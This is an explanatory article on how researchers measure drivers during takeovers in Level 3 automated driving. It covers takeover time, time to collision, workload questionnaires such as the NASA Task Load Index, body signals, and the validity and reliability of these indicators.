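# Choosing human-related indicators to judge takeovers in automated driving

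## What happens in a takeover and what can be measured

In conditionally automated driving, the car steers, brakes and monitors the road under set conditions. The person in the driver's seat may read or watch a film, but must take back control when the car signals. The standards body SAE International calls this Level 3 on its scale from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car also steers and brakes, but its driver must watch the road the whole time. A Level 4 car needs no person to fall back on. Level 3 is awkward because it lets people stop paying attention but still depends on them to take over at short notice.

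A takeover is the driver's return to manual control, and a takeover request is the signal that starts it. Researchers and carmakers judge a takeover partly by whether the car braked hard, wandered in its lane or came close to hitting something. They also measure the driver, using indicators such as workload ratings, gaze recordings and heart rate. Anyone planning a study has to choose among dozens of these human-related indicators, which is hard because the link between heart rate, for example, and a state of mind is indirect.

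### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Few people can buy such a car now. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its Drive Pilot system at the end of 2021 and brought it to Nevada and California in 2023. In the United States it worked only in motorway congestion, in daylight and good weather, on roads that Mercedes had mapped in detail, and at no more than 64 km/h. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶*, reported in November that the new S-Class and the revised EQS come without Drive Pilot. WardsAuto had earlier described work on a successor for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), but by November Mercedes's technology chief was talking of skipping Level 3 and moving to Level 4. BMW has also left Level 3 out of its facelifted 7 Series. According to Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, the company cites weak demand but is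 still developing the technology.

Drive Pilot had been the only Level 3 system available to drivers in the United States, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. General Motors plans to introduce its own Level 3 system with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. One of them, an Arcfox saloon, runs as a pilot fleet on set routes and had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October, according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). Volkswagen has a Level 3 permit in the city of Hefei, but it covers road tests and not sales, according to Lambert (2026) in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

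With so few of these cars in customers' hands, researchers have had to learn about takeovers largely from driving simulators.

### One takeover on the clock

A car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway while its driver is absorbed in a video. A broken-down van that the automation cannot handle blocks the lane ahead. The car issues a takeover request 7 seconds, or about 233 metres, before it would reach the van. This interval is the time budget. Many experiments set it at 7 seconds, and the terms for what happens within it come largely from *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), an ISO technical report.

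The takeover request starts at zero seconds with a tone or a lit message. A Level 3 car can keep driving for a while after the request, and may already be slowing down. The driver notices the signal, looks up from the video and takes a first glance at the road. Cao, Zhou and colleagues call this the orientation stage in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, because the driver is reacting but doesn't yet understand the situation. The driver then puts their hands on the wheel and a foot over the pedal, and may look in the side mirror. These actions overlap, and their order varies between drivers.

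The driver then makes a first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. The time from the request to this input is the takeover time. It averaged 2.89 seconds in a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues with a 7-second budget at 120 km/h. By then, a car at that speed would have covered 96 metres and have 137 metres left, or 4.1 seconds at unchanged speed.

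The driver then carries out the manoeuvre. If changing lanes takes three seconds (a figure chosen only for illustration), the driver finishes 5.9 seconds after the request. ISO calls the time left before the system limit, here 1.1 seconds, the remaining action time. During the stabilisation phase that follows, the car is safely in the next lane, but the driver may still steer less steadily than usual. This phase lasts until the driving is as good as ordinary manual driving. It can outlast the time budget, so a recording that stops seven seconds after the request may not capture all of it.

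### How much takeover time varies

Researchers disagree about when takeover time ends. Some end it when the driver's hands are back on the wheel, or when the driver presses a button to switch the automation off. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, prefer the driver's first deliberate input. They cite earlier findings that the time people need to get their hands and feet in place hardly changes from one situation to another, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. That time is therefore of little use for comparing situations.

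Researchers who agree to measure takeover time up to the driver's first input still use different thresholds for what counts as an input. Among the 71 studies that Cao and colleagues reviewed, the steering threshold ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees and the brake threshold from 0.036% to 10%. The same slow turn of the wheel gives a longer takeover time under a 10-degree threshold than under a 0.25-degree one. Average takeover times from two studies are therefore comparable only if the thresholds match.

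Even with that caution, takeover times vary widely. In a 2019 analysis of 520 published takeover cases, Zhang and colleagues found study averages between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Times were shorter in real cars. In 2019, Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds from these data. We cannot tell from this comparison whether simulators caused the difference, because the two collections also differ in their drivers and situations.

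Some of the variation in takeover time has known sources. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Older drivers in the experiment were no slower. Li and colleagues (2018) did find an age difference when they interrupted people who were reading in a non-urgent situation, with young drivers taking 3.61 seconds and old drivers 4.33. The kind of alert also matters, though less. Yoon and colleagues (2019) measured 2.56 seconds for people on the phone who received a purely visual alert, and 1.88 seconds for people watching a video who received an alert combining light and vibration.

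The average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Takeover times are right-skewed, so most drivers take a few seconds but a smaller number take much longer, and a 7-second budget may be too short for them.

A short takeover time is not a good result in itself, either. When Gold and colleagues cut the time budget from 7 seconds to 5, the average takeover time fell from 2.89 to 2.10 seconds. The drivers were faster because they had less time, and other studies link such tight budgets to overreactions and worse driving. Takeover time only measures when the driver acted, so judging how well they acted also requires measuring takeover quality, which is how safe, stable and comfortable the driving is after the request.

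### Why the car's motion is not enough

Researchers mostly judge takeover quality with vehicle-related measures, which Liang and colleagues sort by direction. Longitudinal measures cover speeding up and slowing down, lateral measures cover movement across the lane, and spatial measures, such as collisions, combine the two. In the studies that Cao and colleagues collected, the most common of these measures was the standard deviation of lane position, which shows how much the car weaves. It appeared in 19 papers, followed by minimum time to collision in 17.

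Time to collision is the time that would remain before a crash if speed and course stayed unchanged. It equals the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. Researchers compute it throughout the takeover and keep the lowest value. Many treat a longer minimum as a sign of a safer takeover, and ISO gives values below 1 or 1.5 seconds as examples of a near miss.

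Minimum time to collision can favour harsh braking. If the next lane is full, the earlier driver, with 137 metres left at 120 km/h, can only brake. At a constant 5 m/s², the car stops about 26 metres short of the van, and the minimum time to collision is 3.2 seconds. At 8 m/s², the car stops far earlier and the minimum is about 4.1 seconds. By this measure the second takeover is clearly better. But 5 m/s² is already firm, and ISO's own examples put emergency braking at around 6 m/s². The second driver gets the better score by braking hard enough to throw everyone against their seat belts.

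Radlmayr and colleagues argued in 2018 that a long minimum time to collision often comes from abrupt braking that drivers find unnatural and uncomfortable. Carmakers have reason to care about comfort as well as crashes, because drivers who dislike takeovers may stop trusting the automation and stop using it. Liang and colleagues conclude that minimum time to collision can be misleading when used alone.

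The car's path shows neither the driver's comfort nor whether the driver checked the mirrors. A driver who moves smoothly into a lane without checking the mirror, and happens to find it empty, leaves the same trace as one who checked first. ISO lists missed mirror checks among its safety measures, along with collisions and hard braking, but only measurements of the driver can reveal them.

### Four kinds of human-related indicator

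Liang and colleagues gathered 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out, drawn from both the car and the person. They divide the human-related ones into four categories, which differ in how well they suit a given study, as the next section explains.

Secondary task performance is how well the driver does on an extra task that the experimenter adds, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. A driver whose mind is fully occupied with the traffic is expected to respond late or not at all. While a Level 3 car drives itself, a film or memory task is the person's main occupation, and ISO advises against calling it secondary then. An added task becomes secondary once the person is driving again.

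Self-reports are the person's own answers, usually to a questionnaire after the drive. Body signals, which the review calls psycho-physiological responses, include heart rate and its variability, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and brain activity. Behavioural indicators are what people visibly do, such as where they look or how they move the wheel.

This last category is hard to separate from the vehicle-related measures. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) used the standard deviation of the steering wheel angle as a sign of workload, while ISO lists it as a measure of driving quality. A sensor in the steering column produces the number in both cases, but researchers draw different conclusions from it. Liang and colleagues count such steering measures as human-related because the driver's thinking and actions determine them.

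### The driver's state before the request and the result after it

Human-related indicators are stand-ins for something that nobody can observe directly, and several of the states behind them are easy to confuse.

Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task uses. It depends on the person as well as the task, so the same lane change uses more of a novice's capacity than a taxi driver's. Situation awareness means perceiving the surroundings, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. In a takeover, that could mean seeing a lorry in the mirror, realising that it is gaining, and expecting it to fill the gap the driver wants to move into. A driver can act fast without it. Gold and colleagues found low situation awareness with the same 7-second time budget that gave an average takeover time of under three seconds.

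Arousal is the general level of bodily and mental activation. Stress is the strain of facing a situation that seems too demanding to handle. Stress raises arousal, but so do effort and excitement, so a faster pulse could come from any of the three. Neither extreme of arousal helps a driver, because low arousal tends to accompany tiredness and very high arousal can lead to overreaction.

Fatigue and drowsiness are also different, although people often use the words interchangeably. Liang and colleagues define fatigue as mental or physical exhaustion, which can come from hard thinking or from long, monotonous monitoring. Drowsiness is a strong inclination to sleep that dulls the senses and slows movement. A driver may be fatigued but wide awake after an hour of demanding work on a laptop. But fatigue often lowers arousal, and if this continues, the driver may become drowsy.

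All of these can describe a driver before the takeover request, when they may help predict what will happen. Some can also be results of the takeover. Workload is the clearest case, since researchers study it both as a cause of slow takeovers and as a consequence of difficult ones. Heart rate in the minute before the request reflects the driver's condition during automated driving. In the half minute after it, heart rate also reflects the alarm, the physical effort of steering and the driver's reaction to the traffic. Averaging over the whole drive mixes the two periods. Questionnaires carry the same risk. A person who rates "the drive" afterwards may be thinking of twenty quiet minutes with a film or of the ten seconds around the van, so the question has to specify which period to rate.

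## What makes an indicator suitable

A team might want to know whether a new warning sound makes the takeover in front of the broken-down van less demanding. It could record drivers' heart rate, time their responses to an added task or ask them to rate their workload. Before choosing, the team needs to know whether each indicator measures workload, how much of the result is noise, and whether measuring it changes how people drive. Ergonomists, who study how people work with technical systems, have long used lists of such requirements. Eight of these requirements matter for takeovers.

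### The requirements and how to test them

Validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what researchers take it to measure. Researchers cannot observe workload directly, so they have to build the case from several kinds of evidence. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, list five kinds from the formal standards for psychological tests. For a workload questionnaire, they would work out roughly like this:

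- **Content:** the questions cover the whole concept, and not just time pressure, for example.
- **Response process:** nothing else strongly biases the answers, such as a wish to please the experimenter.
- **Internal structure:** if the questionnaire has separate scales for mental and physical demand, the answers fall into those two groups.
- **Relations to other variables:** scores go up with other signs of workload (convergent validity) and are largely unrelated to measures of different states (discriminant validity).
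- **Consequences:** using the questionnaire does some good, such as exposing a warning design that overloads people.

Reliability is how consistently an indicator gives the same result when the state is the same. Researchers estimate it by repeating a measurement under unchanged conditions, checking whether answers to a questionnaire's items are consistent, or having two people code the same video. The estimate usually lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than error. A reliable indicator can still be invalid. For example, shoe size can be measured very reliably, but it doesn't indicate workload.

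A sensitive indicator changes when the state it measures changes. The usual test is to make a task harder and see whether the indicator responds. *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment* reports such a test in a simulator for infantry squad leaders, with demand set to low, medium or high. In one task, the share of correct answers hardly changed across these levels. In another, the average error rose from 49.6 degrees at low demand to 57.4 at medium demand, but was 55.0 at high demand. The average error could therefore distinguish low demand from the two higher levels, but it did not increase from medium to high.

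An indicator should also distinguish one driver state from another. To test this, researchers change one state and hold the others as steady as they can. They might compare a takeover that needs a lot of thought with one that is simple but frightening. If heart rate rises equally in both, it cannot distinguish workload from alarm.

Timeliness is how soon a value becomes available after the state changes. Researchers can measure the delay from an event whose time they know, such as the takeover request. The acceptable delay depends on the purpose. A questionnaire after the drive is soon enough for comparing two warning sounds, but a car that adjusts its time budget to the driver needs a value before it sends the request.

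A robust indicator keeps working when conditions change, for example when sunlight falls on a camera or the driver moves. Movement is a particular problem for body signals. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices*, a review, describes an experiment in which participants' heart rate rose because they were squatting, not because they were thinking harder. Physical effort can also hide a rise in mental workload. Since every takeover involves reaching, steering or braking, researchers need to compare the signal during the same mental task with and without those movements.

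Ease of use covers equipment, training, analysis time and drivers' willingness to take part. A pilot run with a few drivers will show how long a session takes and how many recordings are unusable. Intrusiveness is how much the measurement itself changes what the driver does. To test it, researchers can have some drivers take over without the measurement and compare their driving with that of the drivers who had it.

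### How unreliability hides real relations

Low reliability makes a real relation look weaker than it is. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula for this in 1904, and Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, restates it. In words:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The formula follows from how random error affects scores. Random error in indicator A spreads out A's scores, but it is unrelated to B, so it doesn't change how much A and B vary together. A correlation is this shared variation divided by the spread of each measure, so a wider spread makes the correlation weaker.

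Suppose the true correlation between workload and lane weaving is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.5 for the workload indicator and 0.8 for the weaving measure. The researchers will see the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities (√0.4, or about 0.63), which is about 0.32. Workload accounts for a quarter of the variance in weaving (0.5 squared), but it will appear to account for only a tenth.

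An indicator's reliability can easily drop to 0.5 when researchers measure a change. Suppose heart rate has a reliability of 0.9 both before and after the takeover request, and the two values are equally spread out and correlate at 0.8 across drivers. The reliability of the difference is then (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Subtracting removes the stable differences between people but keeps the errors of both measurements. Researchers often need the change anyway, because resting heart rate depends on factors unrelated to the takeover, such as fitness.

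Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities reverses the formula, but the result is only as accurate as the reliabilities used. With an observed correlation of 0.32 and a reliability of 0.8 for the weaving measure, the corrected correlation is 0.43 if the workload indicator's reliability is 0.7, and 0.65 if it is 0.3. Moss points out that the standard methods for calculating the corrected value's margin of error treat the reliabilities as known, when researchers usually have only estimates. So a weak correlation between an indicator and takeover quality is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how reliable both measures were.

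### How the four categories compare

Liang and colleagues rate their four categories of human-related indicators on five of the eight requirements. They based the ratings on an earlier review by Hecht and colleagues and on several other studies.

| Category | Timeliness | Robustness | Implementability | Intrusiveness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary task performance | Medium: no result until the task is complete, so hard to use for split-second judgements | High: reliable across scenarios if the task is standardised | Medium: easy to program, but the driver has to do a specific task | High: the extra workload disturbs natural behaviour | Medium: the task may change the state that researchers want to measure |
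| Self-reports | Low: answers come only afterwards | Medium: resists interference if the questions are good | Low: simple to run on paper or on a screen | Low: does not usually distract drivers during the takeover | Medium: captures the person's own view, but memory and self-judgement limit it |
| Body signals | High: allows monitoring in real time, with data every few milliseconds | Medium: sensitive to noise and surroundings | High: needs special sensors and signal processing | High: often needs sensors that people wear or attach to their skin | High: close link to mental states, but needs careful interpretation and validation |
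| Behavioural indicators | Medium: no result until the behaviour is complete | Medium: depends on the context and on the choice of thresholds | Medium: needs sensors for the car and the driver | Low: drivers generally do not notice the measurement | Medium: objective, but often only a stand-in for what the driver is thinking |

Despite its name, the "implementability" column in effect rates how difficult an indicator is to implement. Surveys score low because they are simple, and body signals score high because they need special sensors. A high score is therefore good for timeliness, robustness and validity, but bad for implementability and intrusiveness.

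The table has no column for reliability, sensitivity or the ability to tell one state from another. It also gives body signals a single rating, although the instruments that record them differ greatly. Matthews and Reinerman-Jones (2015), in *Physiological and Subjective Assessment for Training in Emergent Environments*, describe portable heart recording as straightforward, brain wave recording as challenging because the voltages are so low, and ultrasound measurement of blood flow in the brain as not yet practical outside the laboratory.

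Liang and colleagues' most doubtful rating is the high validity they give body signals. Elsewhere in the same review, they describe the links between body signals and mental states as complex and indirect, and they ask for more research to validate them. When they compare ways of predicting takeover time, they put wearable sensors for the driver's mental state in the lowest of their three grades of evidence, "emerging". *Windows into the mind* (2026), which covers attempts to monitor pilots through brain signals, also reports that valid and reliable measurement proved harder than it had seemed. It is safer to treat the validity of a body signal as an open question until someone has tested that signal for the mental state in question.

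### When measures of the same state disagree

If several indicators measure workload, they should identify the same people as being under heavy load. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, tested this with 150 people operating a simulated unmanned ground vehicle that drove itself through a town. Participants looked for threatening people in a video feed, watched a map for icons that appeared, vanished or moved, or did both at once.

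In four scenarios, the researchers recorded heart activity, brain waves, blood flow to the brain, blood oxygen in the frontal cortex and eye movements. Participants also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that combines six ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

Several of the indicators responded to task demand, but which ones depended on the type of demand. Matthews and Reinerman-Jones compared the results with those of two other simulations, one of a nuclear power plant and one of drones.

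| Simulation | Harder condition | Rise in workload rating | Body signals pointing to more workload | Body signals pointing to less workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear control room (81 people) | Monitoring a gauge, compared with checking or switching controls | 4.9 points | More frontal blood oxygen | Lower heart rate, fewer fast brain waves, more alpha waves (a sign of low arousal) |
| Ground vehicle (150 people) | Watching the map, compared with looking for people | 16.1 points | Lower heart rate variability, more frontal blood oxygen, more theta waves, higher pupil index | Fewer fast brain waves |
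| Ground vehicle (150 people) | Both tasks at once, compared with one | 10.0 points | Shorter eye fixations | None |
| Drones (68 people) | Controlling six, compared with two, under more time pressure | 16.7 points | More fast brain waves | Higher heart rate variability |

Ratings rose in all four comparisons, but heart rate variability fell in one, rose in another and did not change in the other two. Researchers usually take low variability as a sign of high workload, so a team that relied on it alone would have concluded that doing two tasks at once did not increase the ground vehicle operators' workload.

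The disagreement also appeared between individuals. In *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber (2014) used factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of measures that vary together. Each group came from a single sensor system, and no general workload factor linked the groups. Matthews and colleagues (2015) found no general factor either. But when they looked at how much each person changed between low and high workload, heart rate variability and frontal blood oxygen formed a common factor, which they interpreted as effort.

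*Cognitive workload across subjective and electrodermal measures in relation to previous-night sleep*, a more recent study, compared workload ratings with the rise in skin conductance during a task. The correlation was 0.126 and not statistically significant, although the sample could have been inadequate to detect a modest relation.

Indicators can all respond to a harder task and still hardly correlate with each other, because sensitivity describes how a group's average changes. A harder task may raise the average rating and lower the average heart rate variability, but the people with the highest ratings need not be the ones whose variability fell most. An indicator can therefore be good enough for comparing two warning sounds across fifty drivers but useless for deciding whether one particular driver is overloaded.

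Random error cannot explain this. In the ground vehicle experiment, reliabilities ranged from 0.857 to 0.997. By Spearman's formula, even two indicators at the bottom of that range would correlate at about 0.86 if they measured the same thing. But these reliabilities show only that people kept their positions relative to one another from one condition to the next. Someone with a naturally high heart rate will have one in every condition, so heart rate can be reliable without measuring workload.

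The problem could still lie in the measures, and Matthews, De Winter and Hancock describe the weaknesses of each kind. People who rate a whole task afterwards have to combine many moments from memory, and the worst moments can count for too much. They may also rate what happens to them rather than their effort. When Melman and colleagues widened the lanes in a 2018 simulator study, participants drove considerably faster but rated their effort lower. Movement and stress also affect body signals, and people differ in which signal responds most to mental demand. When a second task is added to measure workload, the experimenter cannot fully control how people divide their attention.

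The other explanation is that workload has several components, which a single number may not capture. The brain has separate systems for staying on task, signalling a need for more effort and redirecting attention. Researchers also disagree on how to define workload. One influential paper defines it as the burden on a person of reaching a certain level of performance, and another by the balance between the mental resources a task needs and those the person has.

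Matthews, De Winter and Hancock illustrate the point with a driving simulator. A participant rates their workload on a form after the session, wears electrodes on the fingers during it, or presses a button whenever a beep sounds. Asking the participant to drive faster might raise the ratings, skin conductance and response times together. But someone could also report more workload while their skin conductance falls, because nothing in the three procedures guarantees that their results will agree.

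The three authors think that poor measurement explains only part of the disagreement, and they doubt that even perfect instruments would make the measures interchangeable. However, studies that follow the same person through easier and harder moments tend to find better agreement than studies that compare different people. *Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the field, also suggests that progress has been slow partly because researchers have often used one kind of measure by itself. Neither point justifies using a single workload score, since agreement between measures varies from task to task even within one person.

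Researchers can choose an indicator because it predicts something that matters, such as driving errors, without settling what it measures. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock call this the operational approach. It suits a carmaker that needs a warning system to work, but it gives little reason to expect the same prediction to hold in a different car or situation. The alternative is to treat ratings, body signals and added tasks as measures of different things, and to work out what each one measures. A research team that only wants to compare two warning sounds can avoid much of the dispute over what indicators measure by reporting "rated workload" or "heart rate variability" rather than just "workload".

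### Matching the indicator to the transition

Even a valid and reliable indicator may not suit the takeover under study. The second part of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), a guide to designing takeover experiments, describes measures by four characteristics: the phase of the transition, the type of transition, the scope of the assessment and the data.

ISO assigns takeover time to the phase before the driver's first significant intervention and takeover quality to the phase after it. A team studying how drivers regain an understanding of the road therefore needs an indicator that works in the first few seconds, such as gaze, rather than steering steadiness, which can be measured only once the driver is steering.

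Transitions differ in who starts them. In a system-initiated transition, the car issues a request. A human-initiated transition can be optional, when the driver wants to drive, or mandatory, when a Level 2 system misses an obstacle or switches off without warning and the driver has to notice. Because a mandatory human-initiated transition has no request, it has no takeover time in the usual sense and no obvious point at which to split a heart rate recording into before and after. Researchers have to choose another starting point, such as the moment the obstacle became visible.

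Some drivers may never respond to a takeover request. A Level 3 car may then bring itself to a safe stop, which ISO calls a minimal risk manoeuvre. These drivers have no takeover to assess, but a camera or heart sensor will still have recorded them. Dropping them from the analysis would make the system look better than it is.

An indicator's suitability also depends on its scope and the available data. Minimum time to collision describes a single moment, whereas a workload rating may cover the whole episode, so the two can disagree and both be correct. The recorded data limit what a team can calculate later. For example, the team can't calculate how much a driver's heart rate changed from baseline if nobody recorded it before the takeover request.

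ISO also divides a driver's readiness to take over into parts, including posture, what the hands and eyes are busy with, drowsiness, mind wandering, situation awareness and knowing which driving mode is active. Each part can have its own indicator. To find how much readiness is enough, ISO suggests comparing the indicator with the time and quality of the takeovers that follow, for a specific system in specific traffic conditions. A threshold that works for one car on an empty motorway may therefore be wrong for another car in heavy traffic.

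## Measuring workload with ratings, added tasks and steering

Asking drivers is the quickest way to learn whether a warning sound makes a takeover less demanding. Researchers mostly do this with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that NASA developed for aviation in the 1980s. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988), Hart and Staveland had people rate ten possible sources of workload in 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation, and kept six scales for the index. Babaei and Dingler report over 19,000 citations of that chapter.

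### From six ratings to one score

To fill in the index, the driver who has just steered around the broken-down van rates each of the six scales from 0 to 100. The driver then picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the driver picked it, so it lies between 0 and 5, and the six weights add up to 15.

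| Scale | What the driver judges | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and looking the task needed | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it needed | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure there was | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance | How well it went (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard the driver had to work | 60 | 3 | 180 |
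| Frustration | How irritated, insecure or stressed the driver felt | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | 300 | 15 | 970 |

The plain average of the ratings is 300 / 6, or 50. The weighted score is 970 / 15, or about 65. It is higher because this driver gave the most weight to time pressure and mental demand, which also had the highest ratings.

The weights can change the score a lot. Another driver might give the same six ratings but pick physical demand most often, followed by frustration, performance, effort, mental demand and temporal demand. That driver's score would be 35.

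Hart (2006) explains in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* that the ratings are weighted because people mean different things by workload. Hart has each participant choose between the pairs once, at the start of a study, according to their own definition of workload. In the procedure that *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) describes, participants choose again for each type of task. If a team compares two warning sounds and drivers choose again for each one, a driver's score can change even if all six ratings stay the same, which can't happen with one set of weights per driver.

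The pairs also restrict how the weights can be spread. A driver who chooses consistently always gives the top scale 5 of the 15 points, whether it mattered far more than the next scale or only slightly more.

### The unweighted version and other scales

Many researchers average the six ratings without weighting them, a version known as the Raw TLX. Hart's survey of 550 publications included 29 studies that compared it with the original. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that users could choose either. In a takeover study, where each driver may fill in the form many times, the shorter version is the sensible choice.

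The average can hide the effect the team is looking for. If a better warning sound cut the first driver's time pressure from 80 to 50 and changed nothing else, the raw score would fall by only 5 points. The six ratings are therefore worth reporting separately as well, as researchers did in many of the studies Hart surveyed.

The performance scale runs from good to bad, and some people read it the other way round. A driver who thinks the takeover went very well but marks 90 instead of 10 adds 13 points to the raw score. A practice form with a quick check of the answers catches most such mistakes.

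There is little information on the index's reliability. According to *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of research questionnaires, the original documentation included a test of validity but no measure of reliability. *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.763 for takeovers. Alpha shows how closely the answers to a questionnaire's items go together. With that reliability, by Spearman's formula, a true correlation of 0.5 between the index and a perfectly reliable measure would appear as 0.44.

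Alpha does not suit this questionnaire well, though. Hart describes the six scales as somewhat independent, so they need not agree closely. Alpha also does not show whether a driver would give the same takeover the same ratings a week later.

The Driving Activity Load Index keeps the general method of the NASA index but replaces some of its scales with ones about driving, such as visual demand and interference from other tasks. Other alternatives have only one question. On the Rating Scale Mental Effort, people mark a line that runs from no effort to extreme effort. *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload* (De Waard and Lewis-Evans, 2014) cites a 1996 comparison in which Veltman and Gaillard studied pilots and found this scale more sensitive than the NASA index.

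A single question is also short enough to answer at the wheel. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load than manual driving*, had drivers rate aloud, from 1 to 9, how mentally demanding the drive was. But one number cannot show whether time pressure or mental demand was the problem. Hart points out that teams who make their own version by adding or dropping scales have to establish its validity, sensitivity and reliability again.

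### Which minutes the driver is rating

Drivers rate a takeover, which lasts seconds, after a much longer episode. In the simulator experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 37 people each went through 16 takeovers. Before each one, the car drove itself at 90 km/h for two minutes while the person looked for mistakes, chatted, texted or monitored the drive. The takeover request came 3 or 7 seconds before the hazard. Afterwards the person drove manually until a stop sign came into view, parked in the emergency lane and filled in the index.

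Workload ratings were highest when people had been looking for mistakes, followed by chatting, texting and monitoring. The experiment cannot show whether the takeover was harder after an absorbing task or people were rating the task itself. Ratings were also higher when people had found the task more distracting (a correlation of 0.544).

Workload ratings did not differ significantly between time budgets of 3 and 7 seconds, although 3 seconds is a very short time to look up and act. Perhaps the few seconds of the takeover had little influence on ratings that also reflected the minutes around it. The takeover did have some influence, because people gave higher ratings when they had to avoid an obstacle than when they only had to keep their lane.

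To keep the film out of the rating, the instruction could read: "Rate only the time from the warning tone until you were driving steadily again. Leave out the film and the parking." If the team also wants to know how demanding the film was, it needs a separate form. Pausing the simulator for the rating soon after the manoeuvre gives people less time to forget it.

Hart notes that what people did just before can influence their rating, so half the drivers should hear the new warning sound first and the other half the old one. Hart also notes that people adapt the scale to the range of experiences in the experiment. Giving everyone an easy and a hard practice takeover gives them the same points of reference.

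Even a well-timed rating is a single number and, as de Waard and Lewis-Evans point out, cannot show how workload varied during the task. A driver who was overwhelmed for one second and calm for the next six might give the same rating as one who was moderately busy throughout.

### Why a stopped car scored higher than a braking one

These ratings are hard to interpret, as a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute shows. Yan, Pichen and colleagues (2024) selected 38 papers for *Compilation of suitable safety indicators for the evaluation of Human-Machine Interaction* and sorted the takeovers by trigger. Static triggers were mostly obstacles such as roadworks or a broken-down car, while dynamic triggers were moving vehicles, such as a car ahead that braked suddenly.

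| Measure | Static trigger | Dynamic trigger | Size of difference (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (NASA index, 0 to 100) | 39.2 | 29.7 | 0.62 |
| Maximum longitudinal acceleration | 4.4 m/s² | 6.1 m/s² | 0.74 |
| Time to collision | 3.29 s | 2.39 s | 0.84 |
| Takeover time | 2.49 s | 2.32 s | 0.23 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual values are spread. A value of 0.62 means the average workload ratings were about six tenths of a standard deviation apart. With dynamic triggers, drivers braked harder and came closer to a collision, yet rated the takeovers as less demanding. All six experts the researchers interviewed had expected the opposite.

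Three of the experts suggested that drivers can need extra effort to identify and assess a stationary object. Yan and colleagues suspected that the non-driving tasks explained the difference in ratings. If drivers in the studies with static obstacles had more demanding tasks beforehand, and they rated those tasks too, the obstacles may not have affected the ratings.

The researchers analysed an indicator if at least four studies reported it, with at least one in each category, so one side of a comparison could rest on a single study. They estimated values from diagrams when papers gave no figures. The comparison is largely between experiments, so it also reflects differences in drivers, simulators and instructions.

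The finding may still be partly real, because danger and workload are different. When the car ahead brakes, the obvious response is to brake, and two of the experts described braking as intuitive. When a van blocks the lane, the driver may have to choose between stopping and changing lanes, check the mirror and judge a gap. Drivers braked sooner but steered later with dynamic triggers, which fits this account.

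However, moving traffic is not always easy to handle. In *Physiological indicators of driver workload during car-following scenarios and takeovers*, the automation followed the car ahead at a distance of either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, and the shorter gap could significantly increase workload in the takeover. To compare the two kinds of trigger directly, a study would need the same drivers to face both after the same non-driving task and rate their workload over the same few seconds.

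### Has the index come to define workload?

In 2014, de Winter criticised the way researchers use the NASA index. He argued that workload is a useful concept with no physical quantity behind it, so the measuring procedure largely defines the word, which makes the choice of procedure important. Yet researchers were choosing the index because others had used it, so much so that "workload" was becoming another name for the score. Old complaints about the questionnaire had also not been addressed.

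De Waard and Lewis-Evans agreed with much of this in their reply. They compared workload with intelligence, noting that an IQ test measures IQ rather than intelligence itself. They also agreed that researchers copy one another's choice of scale, but thought it too simplistic to expect any questionnaire to capture workload. People who are tired or under pressure can maintain their performance by trying harder, sometimes without realizing it, so ratings and driving performance can both miss the extra effort.

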